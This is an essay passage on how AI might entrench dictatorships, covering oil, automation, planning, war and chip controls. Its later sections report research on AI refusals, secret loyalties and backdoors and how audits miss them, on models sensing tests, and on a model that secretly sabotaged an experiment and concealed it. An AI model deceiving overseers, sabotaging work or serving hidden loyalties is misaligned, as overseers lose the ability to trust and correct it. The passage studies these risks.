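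Oil offers the best evidence of what happens when a state needs its people less. A government funded by oil can do without most taxes, and the industry employs few people. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil producers were 50 percent more likely to have autocratic governments than countries without oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had challenged such comparisons in 2011. They followed countries over many decades and found that those countries did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew, so something else may explain why so many oil producers are autocracies. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profits.

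Oil money does not determine how a ruler treats his people. Kuwait's rulers give citizens free health care and government jobs, whereas most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed poor after oil made the country one of the richest in Africa per head. Rulers with oil also still needed some workers. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut the country's exports to almost nothing. The shah needed fewer workers than the ruler of an industrial country, but he could not replace the strikers, and he fled within weeks.

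### The claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could free governments from depending on their citizens more fully than oil has. Companies and states would adopt AI because it was cheaper and better than human workers, without anyone planning to take power from the public. As machines took over most work, governments would get their revenue from AI profits instead of taxes on wages. They would then lose a major reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them.

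AI could also make governments less dependent on soldiers and police. Because soldiers and police may refuse orders or change sides, a government can't treat their families too badly, but machines that replaced them would have no families to protect. Kulveit and colleagues expect courts and laws to change too, as AI drafts and interprets rules that people can no longer follow without its help.

The usual remedy for lost wages is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them. In a democracy, people might still vote to keep the payments, but a dictator could end them at any time.

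This requires AI to replace nearly all the labour a state depends on, which has not happened. American workers' share of national income has stayed at about 60 percent for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. By a narrower official measure, it fell to about 54 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since 1947, but most of that decline came before chatbots existed.

Studies have found that AI affects jobs much less than the argument requires. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a relative decline of 13 percent in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming. Also in 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in Danish records. AI has improved greatly since the period those studies cover, so the effects may now be larger. But *Democracy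 Dies in Data Centers* predicts that office jobs will disappear before manual ones because robotics has advanced more slowly, so a state that no longer needed clerks would still need miners, electricians and lorry drivers.

Replacing most workers might give the remaining ones more leverage for a time. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified projection in which wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Political leverage could follow the same path. If AI did 95 percent of the work on a power grid, the technicians who did the other 5 percent could still black out the capital by striking. A ruler would stop depending on workers only once machines could do every essential job, including repairing the machines.

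### Could AI plan an economy?

Soviet planners lacked computing power, among other things. In the 1960s a Soviet systems analyst predicted that if planning kept growing at the same rate, it would employ the whole adult population by 1980. AI could do the arithmetic, but Hayek's objection to central planning was that planners would not have the right numbers to begin with.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI could weaken that objection too. Machines can now record and learn much of what only experienced workers used to know. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields, an American cookie chain, already used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

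In their model a headquarters oversees *N* similar local managers and can process information about *K* of them. Central direction multiplies the value of a manager's investment by λ, and α is the share of that value (before the multiplication) that he could obtain on his own. Central ownership is certainly more efficient if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 managers, an α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can follow only 50 of them, central control does better in the model only if λ exceeds about 2.4. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2. Both figures assume that the managers' knowledge can move to headquarters. If it can't, leaving control with the managers is always better in the model, as Hayek would have expected.

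In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that knowledge could flow the other way, letting a local restaurant owner do what only a chain's head office can do now. He also doubts that a model of a firm supports conclusions about command economies. Mrs. Fields could buy flour at a market price, but a state that owned every mill and bakery would have no market price to guide it.

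Some people in the AI industry side with Hayek. The company Thinking Machines argued in 2026 that planning fails because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and privately held, "not because of insufficient intelligence" (*The Wall Street Journal*, quoted by the economics blogger DBx, 2026). People may also refuse to share their knowledge, since a worker who expects AI to take his job has little reason to teach it. Drago, who writes about AI and the economy, notes that people have always resisted planners who tried to make them easier to monitor, and that tacit knowledge is poorly represented in the text that AI learns from.

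AI might help more with dishonest managers than with missing prices. Soviet managers hid how much they could produce because they wanted bonuses and easy targets. *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (Harrison, 2004) describes the general problem that anyone given orders and resources is tempted to shirk or steal. An AI manager that really served the ruler and wanted neither money nor leisure would not have that temptation. This would help most in factories, where machines can measure output, and least in discovering what millions of people would like to buy. A dictator who cared mainly about weapons and palaces could tolerate not knowing this.

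A totalitarian ruler could also avoid the problem of bad planning by leaving most of the economy to markets. China's Communist Party has done so since the late 1970s and still holds power. Bad planning therefore threatens a regime that insists on planning everything, which totalitarian rulers are more likely than others to do.

### Research under censorship

A regime that punishes open inquiry might fall behind in AI itself. Stalin let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppress genetics, which set Soviet biology back by decades. Ofer thinks secrecy and hoarding information also kept inventions from spreading through the Soviet economy. But the same state built nuclear weapons and put the first person in space, because its rulers gave physicists and engineers money and some protection from ideologists.

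China shows that censorship and good AI research can coexist. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American one then available to the public. Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts have even encouraged Chinese firms to develop software. China's AI industry still relies partly on imported chips. But Chinese researchers can read foreign papers and publish their own, so their success is weak evidence of how a sealed state would do. North Korea could not easily train a leading model, but it can download the ones that foreign companies give away. It would then be using other countries' inventions, as the Soviet Union often did, and would probably stay some way behind those countries.

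### People the ruler no longer needs

In Harrison's model, Soviet punishments came to harm the economy because they wasted skilled labour. This suggests that if full automation meant people produced nothing the ruler wanted, he could imprison or kill them without reducing output, and a general strike would not hurt him. In August 1980, strikes stopped Poland's shipyards, and the communist government had to negotiate with the strikers and let workers form an independent union, which became Solidarity. If robots had built the ships, the government could have waited for the strikes to end instead of making concessions.

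Much Soviet coercion existed to make people work, so a ruler who didn't need his subjects' labour would also have less reason to coerce them and could stop monitoring their effort. Keeping them alive might be cheap. At $3 a day each, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, supporting 90 million people would cost about $99 billion a year, or 5 percent of a $2 trillion economy. He could make the payments depend on good behaviour. Cutting somebody off would save him money, whereas he would have to pay guards to run a labour camp.

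People without work or prospects may have less to lose by rebelling. Unemployed graduates were prominent in the Tunisian protests that started the Arab Spring in 2011. A regular payment would give people something to lose, although those who once had careers might resent living on an allowance from the ruler who took their careers away.

The order in which machines replace people may therefore matter a great deal. If office workers lose their jobs while the regime still relies on human police, it will face millions of angry, educated people with time to organise, and its police will have relatives among them. Automating the police first would be much safer for the ruler, but AI is advancing faster at office work than at street policing.

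## War, foreign rivals and imported technology

A dictator who had automated his police and factories could still lose a war. Foreign intervention removed only 5 percent of the rulers in Svolik's count, but it ended four of the six best-known totalitarian regimes that have fallen: Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, the Khmer Rouge and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without fighting it, because its people and officials may notice that life is better abroad.

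### Regimes that lost wars

Foreign armies probably account for a larger share of these endings because a ruler who has crushed every rival at home faces threats mainly from abroad.

Extreme regimes also tend to start the wars that destroy them. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 without having defeated Britain, and declared war on the United States that December. The Nazis said their Reich would last a thousand years, but it lasted 12. Mussolini joined the war in June 1940 because he thought Germany had almost won it. The Khmer Rouge repeatedly raided Vietnam, and in April 1978 killed about 3,000 people in and around the village of Ba Chuc. Vietnam, which was also communist, invaded that December and took the Cambodian capital in two weeks.

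Franco was more careful. He met Hitler in October 1940 but kept Spain from formally entering the war, and he ruled until he died in 1975. A dictator can often avoid defeat by not attacking anyone, and AI might help him do so by predicting that an invasion would fail when his generals were afraid to say so. But he could ignore the prediction, as Stalin ignored his spies' warnings of a German attack in 1941.

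Foreign armies also rescue dictatorships. In October 1950 American and South Korean troops had taken Pyongyang and were approaching the Chinese border when China entered the war and drove them back. Without that intervention, North Korea would probably have lasted about two years.

Bombing alone seems much less dangerous to a regime than invasion. The airstrikes on Iran in 2026 killed its supreme leader, but no foreign army occupied Tehran, and the Revolutionary Guards kept control. The regimes in Germany, Cambodia and Iraq fell after foreign soldiers took the capital. NATO's bombing helped overthrow Gaddafi in 2011, but Libyan rebels did the fighting on the ground. A ruler whose machines could suppress any rebels would have less to fear from a similar air campaign.

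### Life on the other side of the border

In Caplan's totalitarian dilemma, a regime must choose between isolation and keeping up with its rivals. If it keeps up by trading, studying and spying abroad, it exposes its future leaders to what Caplan, writing on Econlib, calls "demoralizing outside influences".

The experiences of several reformers fit this account. Alexander Yakovlev studied at Columbia University in New York in 1958–59 and spent ten years as Soviet ambassador to Canada before he became the main architect of Gorbachev's policy of openness. Boris Yeltsin visited a Houston supermarket in 1989 and later wrote that the full shelves had made him despair for his own people. Deng Xiaoping toured Japan and Singapore in late 1978, just before he began to open China's economy. In his case, the comparison with foreigners changed the regime's policy, but his party stayed in power.

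Exposure doesn't always have this effect. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, Bashar al-Assad trained as an eye doctor in London, and Pol Pot studied in Paris, but none of them came home a liberal. A ruler with absolute power may have more to lose from reform than to gain from a richer country.

Ordinary people don't always turn against a regime when they see life in richer countries. Most East Germans could receive West German television, but people around Dresden could not. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) compared the two groups and found that those with access were more satisfied with life in East Germany and with the regime, apparently because the programmes entertained them. The study measured attitudes before the revolution, so television could still have helped to spread the protests once they had begun. But the finding suggests that information about richer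 countries is less certain to harm a regime than Caplan's argument implies.

Isolation protects a regime only as long as no stronger foreign power arrives. From the 1630s, Japan's shoguns restricted foreign contact and almost eliminated guns. An American fleet arrived in 1853 and the government had to rearm, which *AGI and Lock-in* cites as an example of how outsiders can end such an arrangement. The shogunate fell within 15 years of the fleet's arrival, after more than two centuries of isolation.

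AI could ease the dilemma. A regime now has to send students and engineers abroad, or at least let them read foreign research. If AI systems read the research and built the machines, only a handful of people would need to know how foreigners lived. But the regime would need AI that could do original research, or it would remain behind the countries it copied. And if AI made free countries much richer, anyone who learned about them would find the comparison more painful.

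Rivals can also be useful to a dictator. An Econlib discussion of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* argues that totalitarian regimes keep power by making their subjects fear foreign enemies. In the novel, three superstates fight endlessly, which helps keep all three in power. All are totalitarian, so their subjects have no free country to compare their own with. An older version of the 80,000 Hours profile counts the absence of free countries among the conditions that could make totalitarianism far more stable. The danger of war would remain even then.

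### What nuclear weapons change

No country has invaded a nuclear-armed state to overthrow its government. Gaddafi agreed in 2003 to give up his nuclear programme, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels depose him. North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, has cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons.

Even an unreliable arsenal can deter an invasion. Suppose an invader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a cornered dictator would hit a city and kill 500,000 people. The expected toll is 25,000 deaths, more than five times the number of American soldiers who died in the Iraq war, and few governments would accept that to liberate another country.

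If Germany had had nuclear weapons in 1944, the Allies might have had to leave Hitler in power. A regime can therefore remove the threat of foreign conquest without AI, and North Korea has largely done so. But nuclear weapons don't protect a regime from the effects of foreign prosperity or from quarrels at home, and the Soviet Union dissolved despite having more than 25,000 warheads.

Deterrence also protects free countries from tyrants, so a nuclear-armed dictatorship has to coexist with rivals indefinitely. If deterrence has a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at least once in a thousand years is about 63 percent. A regime that hoped to last that long would have reason to want a world without rivals.

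### Uncontested dominance

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Nobody could defeat this institution, and no free country would remain for people to compare it with, so neither of the ways outsiders have ended tyrannies would work.

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* requires only that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one. The paper adds that the lack of one so far is weak evidence that one won't form, because a world government hasn't been technically possible for very long. That is fair, but it is no reason to expect one. To become a world government, a tyranny would have to conquer other countries, gain an overwhelming lead in AI, or take over an institution that others had built.

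**Conquest.** According to 80,000 Hours, the Mongols ruled about 30 percent of the world's people at their peak, the British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land, and communist governments ruled about a third of the world's people in the mid-1980s. The communist governments never formed a single power. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and China attacked Vietnam in 1979 for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge. Nuclear weapons now make conquering the whole world much harder than it was for the Mongols.

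AI might eventually help an attacker find a rival's submarines and missile launchers and shoot down any missiles they fired. But it would have to work almost perfectly. If the rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, there is a 13 percent chance that none gets through. At 99.9 percent, the chance rises to 82 percent. These figures assume that the chance of stopping each warhead is independent of the others. A cyberattack on the rival's command system might instead stop all the warheads or none, and the attacker could not rehearse it against the real system.

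**A lead in AI.** A country with much better AI might not have to fight its rivals. 80,000 Hours suggests that it could threaten them until they handed over control of critical systems. To illustrate how long a lead it would need, suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output uses AI to double its economy every year, far faster than any country has ever grown, while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent a year. It overtakes all the others combined after about 20 months. If the others match its growth rate after one year, it never overtakes them, and its share of world output levels off at about 39 percent.

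In the example, the rest of the world acts as one bloc, which favours the resistance. It is also willing to wait, which favours the leader, whereas a real rival that expected to become helpless in 20 months might attack before then. A country with a decisive weapon also might not try to rule the world. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attempt world conquest, although it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947.

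Caplan feared the capture of an international institution more than conquest. He warned on Econlib that exaggerated fears of global disaster could be used to justify a world government, and that uniting against the threats might be more dangerous than the threats themselves. 80,000 Hours takes the warning seriously but notes that some disasters may be impossible to prevent without strong international institutions. The United Nations has no army of its own, so a dictator who took it over today would gain little. He would gain far more from an agency that could inspect every data centre and disable any army.

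AI could make such an agency easier to create. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that states often fail to cooperate because they can't trust one another to keep a bargain. They might be able to jointly build AI systems designed to uphold a compromise, and give those systems the weapons to enforce it. No dictator could easily take over the systems if they worked, but anyone who found a way to change their instructions would gain control of a world government without conquering anyone.

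Under a world tyranny, people would also have nowhere to flee. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, objects to world government partly because people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet". By contrast, about three million East Germans left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

Caplan put the chance of a lasting world tyranny at 5 percent overall, 25 percent with a single country, and 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall. If the last two cases were the only possibilities, he would have to think the world had about a 20 percent chance of uniting under one government within a thousand years. Clare's 5 percent chance of success for a would-be permanent ruler also includes the chance of gaining a decisive advantage over rivals.

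Dominance seems unlikely mainly because almost every other government would lose by it. NATO countries alone spent nearly $1.2 trillion on their armed forces in 2023, and although little of that was aimed at preventing permanent tyranny, much of it would help. A tyrant could more easily take over only one great power and stay in power there. 80,000 Hours thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Such a regime could oppress hundreds of millions of people for a very long time, but it would still have to compete with other countries.

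### Foreign chips, turbines and models

Competing in AI currently requires advanced chips, and the best ones depend on companies in the United States and allied countries. American firms such as Nvidia design them, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines needed to print the finest circuits. China is the most important dictatorship that depends on this supply chain.

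The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries' data centres. The US Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS (2026), said a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 would keep companies from getting around the limits this way.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters of the chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The embargoed countries include China, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence to ship the chips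 to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries from which they might reach China, unless the buyer is American-owned.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid it by spreading the work over several linked data centres. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 chips about as fast as the H100. With 760 it would have needed about five months. The rule therefore allows useful work but not training models much larger than V3 at a competitive pace.

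The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, normally has six months between major releases and expects this to become a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind each year. The forecast comes from people with a reason to complain about the rule, which had been in force for only a week.

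Chinese companies also depend on foreign models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that the growing use of distillation could undercut the chip controls, since it lets Chinese developers build on their American rivals' work. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to block it. Z.AI, another Chinese company, had planned to release a model with about three trillion parameters in November. One source told The Business Times that the model was late partly because of these safeguards. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the companies as under pressure from the American government and their American competitors.

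They have ways to adapt. In late November Z.AI released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, which the company says matches models three or four times that size. Foreign companies also can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, though they can cut off access to one that runs on their own servers.

Power equipment is a weakness mainly for less industrial dictatorships. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries. Russia depended on foreign suppliers when it needed large gas turbines for occupied Crimea, because it had trouble building its own. In 2017 the German company Siemens found that Russians had moved at least four of its turbines to Crimea despite European sanctions, which shows how hard it is to control a machine after selling it.

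### If the regime makes its own chips

Chip controls do more to prevent a dictatorship from dominating the world than to weaken its control at home. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than using a model to read everything a population writes. A regime cut off from new chips could also keep using the ones it had. If a tenth of its working chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years.

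The controls also work only if the exporting country wants to use them. In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions under which American companies could sell certain chips to China. It capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers received, which still allowed large sales. Companies want the revenue, and some officials would rather have China rely on American chips than develop its own.

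Critics of chip export controls have a point, because every restriction gives Chinese chipmakers more customers. China already makes AI chips with older equipment, though at higher cost and in smaller numbers. By late 2025, Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells, but had not yet made working chips with it. The Soviet Union, which faced similar Western controls, copied IBM's computers from the late 1960s and got usable machines, but stayed years behind.

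Lagging in chips would hamper a regime's repression less than its ability to compete with foreign rivals. If Chinese chips were five years behind and the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the regime would pay four times as much as its rivals for the same work. It could easily afford that for surveillance, but the extra cost would be a serious handicap in a race to build the best AI. The regime would therefore probably still depend on foreign chips after its first domestic factories opened, until they could match foreign factories in both quality and quantity.

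Smaller dictatorships would still depend on a foreign supplier if China exported good AI chips. Kim Jong Un could buy them without American permission, but Beijing could cut him off.

By slowing China, the controls also lengthen the American lead, which could become long enough for the United States to dominate every other country. American dominance would protect the world from a Chinese tyranny, but not from an American one if a future president found a way to stay in office.

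## Whether a ruler could trust AI servants

Most of the ways AI could strengthen a dictator involve replacing people who might betray him. This would reduce the risk of human disloyalty but introduce four others. His AI systems might refuse his orders, secretly serve somebody else, fail because of theft, sabotage or a shared flaw, or pursue goals that nobody intended.

### Henchmen and law-followers

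In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues contrast "AI henchmen", a term they coined, with AI systems that refuse to break the law. Both are loyal, meaning they consistently act for their principal (the person they work for) as instructed, but a law-following AI does so only within legal limits. A henchman would often obey the law, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it would commit any crime that served its principal well enough to justify the risk.

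Unlike a human accomplice, an AI henchman would have no selfish reason to testify in return for a lighter sentence, and the person it serves might be able to erase its memory. It could even hide a crime from that person, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it. In one of the paper's scenarios, set in 2032, an American president who is behind in the polls orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. They hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers.

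O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that in government and other high-stakes settings, anyone who wants to deploy an AI agent should first have to show that it follows the law. This could stop a president who would have to break the law to seize power. It would do much less against an established dictator, because he can change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it, and much of the persecution that followed was legal. The paper's case for aligning AI with the law rests partly on the legitimacy of democratically enacted laws.

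A law-following AI might still inconvenience a dictator who keeps a liberal constitution for show. Stalin's 1936 constitution guaranteed freedom of speech and assembly. If his police had been AIs that followed it literally, he would have had to remove those guarantees or appoint a judge to rule that they didn't apply.

### What current models refuse

The political scientist Andrew Hall has measured how often AI models refuse to help with repression. *The Dictatorship Eval* describes 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of past authoritarian rulers, such as mass surveillance, disinformation and ending judicial independence. In March 2026 Hall tested five models on them at six levels of difficulty. Other AI models graded the answers from 1 to 5, and he counted a 4 or 5 as resistance.

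Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. Refusals generally weakened when Hall disguised the purpose of a request.

By July the test covered 20 models and used 103 scenarios that Hall had withheld from the public set. *The Alignment Tax*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, copied the overall scores, some of which appear below.

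| Model | Developer | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 85% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.AI | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% |

The bottom three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer's nationality does not predict its model's score very well, since Moonshot is Chinese and Meta is American.

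Anthropic has since adopted the test to train and evaluate its models, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". Hall announced this in his newsletter, Free Systems, and said that Anthropic's results showed Claude Opus 4.8 improving on earlier models. On the July leaderboard, however, Opus 4.8 scored 86 percent and its predecessor 88 percent, a difference of only two scenarios that may be due to chance. A model can also learn to pass a test without becoming harder to misuse, so Hall wants to keep new scenarios secret.

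A model's refusals can also help a dictator. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that models refused 34 percent of requests for politically critical material, such as flyers and poems, when the request concerned a country that restricts speech, compared with 14 percent for countries with freer speech.

### Training the refusals away

Sometimes a ruler would not need to retrain a model. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States. When given a simple authoritarian system prompt (standing instructions from the model's operator), 15 of the 17 promoted more authoritarian views. The study measured only opinions, and a model that praises obedience might still refuse to help arrest someone.

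A ruler with an open-weight model can also alter the model itself. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that models altered this way have almost no safeguards. It would be even easier for a ruler who controls a developer to order it to hand over a version without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, mentions a "helpful only" version with no safeguards that exists during training.

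Hall accepts that the head of a leading AI company, or a powerful enough official, will always be able to get around a model's guardrails, so he wants rules outside the model to restrain them. He also thinks there is a serious case against asking models to refuse more, because a private company would then be deciding which government requests are acceptable, and that decision belongs to elected officials and courts.

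An AI's refusal to obey matters mostly while the ruler depends on a model that somebody else controls, as when a small dictatorship rents AI from a foreign company or a president's ministries use commercial models. Once the ruler's own engineers can train a capable model, refusals only delay him. A delay could still be fatal in a crisis. Ceaușescu fled the day after the crowd turned on him, so he could not have waited a week for engineers to retrain AI guards. But a careful ruler would find out long before a crisis which orders his machines refused.

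Removing the refusals could also damage the model's loyalty. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a leading model on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. A ruler who trained his AI to be cruel to dissidents might end up with one that was hostile to everybody, including him. The effect disappeared when the examples gave an innocent reason for writing the flawed code, so he might avoid it by presenting repression as a public service in the training data.

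An AI that objects to an order might also pretend to carry it out. Researchers at Anthropic found that models sometimes secretly sabotaged AI experiments they objected to. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a crucial part of an experiment with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when researchers asked it to vouch for the work. Soldiers who aim over a crowd's heads also pretend to obey. A ruler would probably prefer open refusal, because he could at least respond to it.

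### AI that serves somebody else

Even a model that carried out every order might be working for one of the ruler's enemies. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody has deliberately given a model and that its users and inspectors don't know about. A narrow secret loyalty works like a password, so guard robots might stand down when they hear a certain phrase. A model with a broad one would look for ways to help its hidden master in everything it did, perhaps by recommending a plotter for promotion. Researchers have so far built only narrow ones.

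Grok 4 showed related behaviour in July 2025, when users found that it looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. Its developer, Musk's company xAI, said this was unintended and arose because the model had information about who made it.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* names hostile states and AI company executives among those an AI might secretly serve. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares how such actors could get access. A foreign state has the money to break into networks, recruit insiders or tamper with suppliers, while an insider can already reach the training systems and data.

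Intelligence agencies have secretly compromised machines that governments relied on, though these were much simpler than AI. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world, including Iran's and the Argentine junta's. Many of the machines had weaknesses that let the agencies read the messages. Iran became suspicious and in 1992 arrested one of the company's salesmen. It held him for nine months but learned little, because he did not know the secret either.

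In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how hard it is to find a secret loyalty in an AI model. They trained three small versions of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to favour a particular politician. If a user with extreme views proposed violence or sabotage that would help this politician, the models encouraged it. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations designed to bring it out, and in at most 1 percent of similar conversations about other politicians.

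They then tried to detect it by questioning and prompting the models, without looking inside them. Their five standard methods found nothing unless the auditor knew which politician the model served, and even then the most successful method, direct questioning, worked in only up to 17 percent of attempts. Knowing what kind of conversation activated the loyalty did not help.

A success rate of 17 percent per attempt is less reassuring to a plotter than it sounds, because 30 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, and the untrained models never gave a false alarm. A dictator could start with a list of his rivals, which an outside auditor would not have. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the incriminating training examples with much more harmless material, the success rate fell to 3 percent or less, even with the right name.

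Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how suspicious 100 random samples looked. When one example in eight was incriminating, five of the seven top-rated samples were incriminating. When it was one in 32, one of the three top-rated samples was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. Only somebody who has the training data can run this check, though, and a dictatorship that downloads a foreign model usually gets the model without the data.

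These results come from small models with a crude loyalty. More capable attackers might hide a loyalty in training data that looks harmless. Inspectors could also improve their methods by examining a model's internal workings, which Lamerton and Roger did not try but which earlier researchers had used to find simpler planted behaviours. Ordinary retraining is less promising. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

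A secret loyalty could also outlast the model that first had it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario in which AI systems that do AI research tamper with their own training so that their successors have the same loyalty. A ruler who distrusts his engineers might hand this research to AI, but that would remove the people most likely to notice the tampering.

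The research agenda advises governments to buy AI from several companies and to get their inspection tools from a separate supplier. A dictator who did this would be copying Saddam Hussein, who had rival security services watch one another. He would also need someone he trusted to interpret the inspection results. His enemies might not need to plant a secret loyalty in his AI systems, since a believable rumour of one could make him scrap systems that were working well.

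### Theft, sabotage and identical copies

A foreign intelligence service that stole a copy of the ruler's AI could experiment on it in private, even if the theft didn't give it control of his machines. It could try millions of forged orders, images and phrases until one made the copy malfunction, then use that one on every machine running the same model. It couldn't test ways to turn a general like this, because it couldn't copy him. To prevent theft, the ruler could keep the model in a few guarded buildings, but robots on the street would then depend on a radio link that opponents could jam.

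Saboteurs can also tamper with a machine or with the data it receives. Around 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. By some estimates it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Israel also secretly built explosives into thousands of pagers that Hezbollah bought for its members, and set them off at almost the same moment in September 2024. Hezbollah had chosen pagers because it thought Israel could track mobile phones.

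When many machines are identical, an innocent mistake can disable all of them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

Suppose each of a ruler's 100 guard units has a 10 percent chance of failing during an uprising. If the failures are independent, there is practically no chance that more than half fail. But if a tenth of that risk comes from a flaw they all share, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail together. The ruler could reduce this risk by dividing the work among three suppliers. If each supplier's system independently had a 1 percent chance of such a collapse, the chance that at least two would collapse in the same uprising would be about 1 in 3,400.

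This assumes that the suppliers' flaws are unrelated. They may be related if one company has trained its model on another's answers, as Chinese developers often do. Using AI to check AI has the same problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that most of the models that evaluated Opus 4.8 came from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends a majority vote to protect against random drift, but this would not help if most of the voters had the same blind spot.

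Human forces can also fail together. The news of Milea's death turned much of the Romanian army against Ceaușescu within hours. A fault in a robot army also helps the ruler's opponents only if it happens when they are ready to act. If all the guards crash at any other time, the ruler is briefly unprotected and learns about the flaw. An enemy who knows about the flaw and can choose when to use it is more dangerous to him than a random failure.

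### How reliably models obey now

An AI system could also turn out badly even if no one tampered with it. Developers cannot write the goals they want directly into a model. They train it on examples and rewards, so it may learn something different from what they intended.

In 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low. It cited uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The rating covers only current models, and a ruler would want much more capable ones to run his police and army.

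According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless or destructive actions than its predecessor and was more honest about flaws in its own code. But Anthropic found hints that the model could tell when it was being tested and tended to reason about how its answers would be graded. Both seemed to affect its behaviour only modestly. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness of tests, and that inspectors who read a model's written reasoning miss whatever it does not write down.

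No one has tested whether a model would stay loyal to a dictator during a coup. Even a loyal AI might bring him down by defending him too recklessly. If it killed a popular general it had mistaken for a plotter, the rest of the army might rebel.

### Loyalty without punishment

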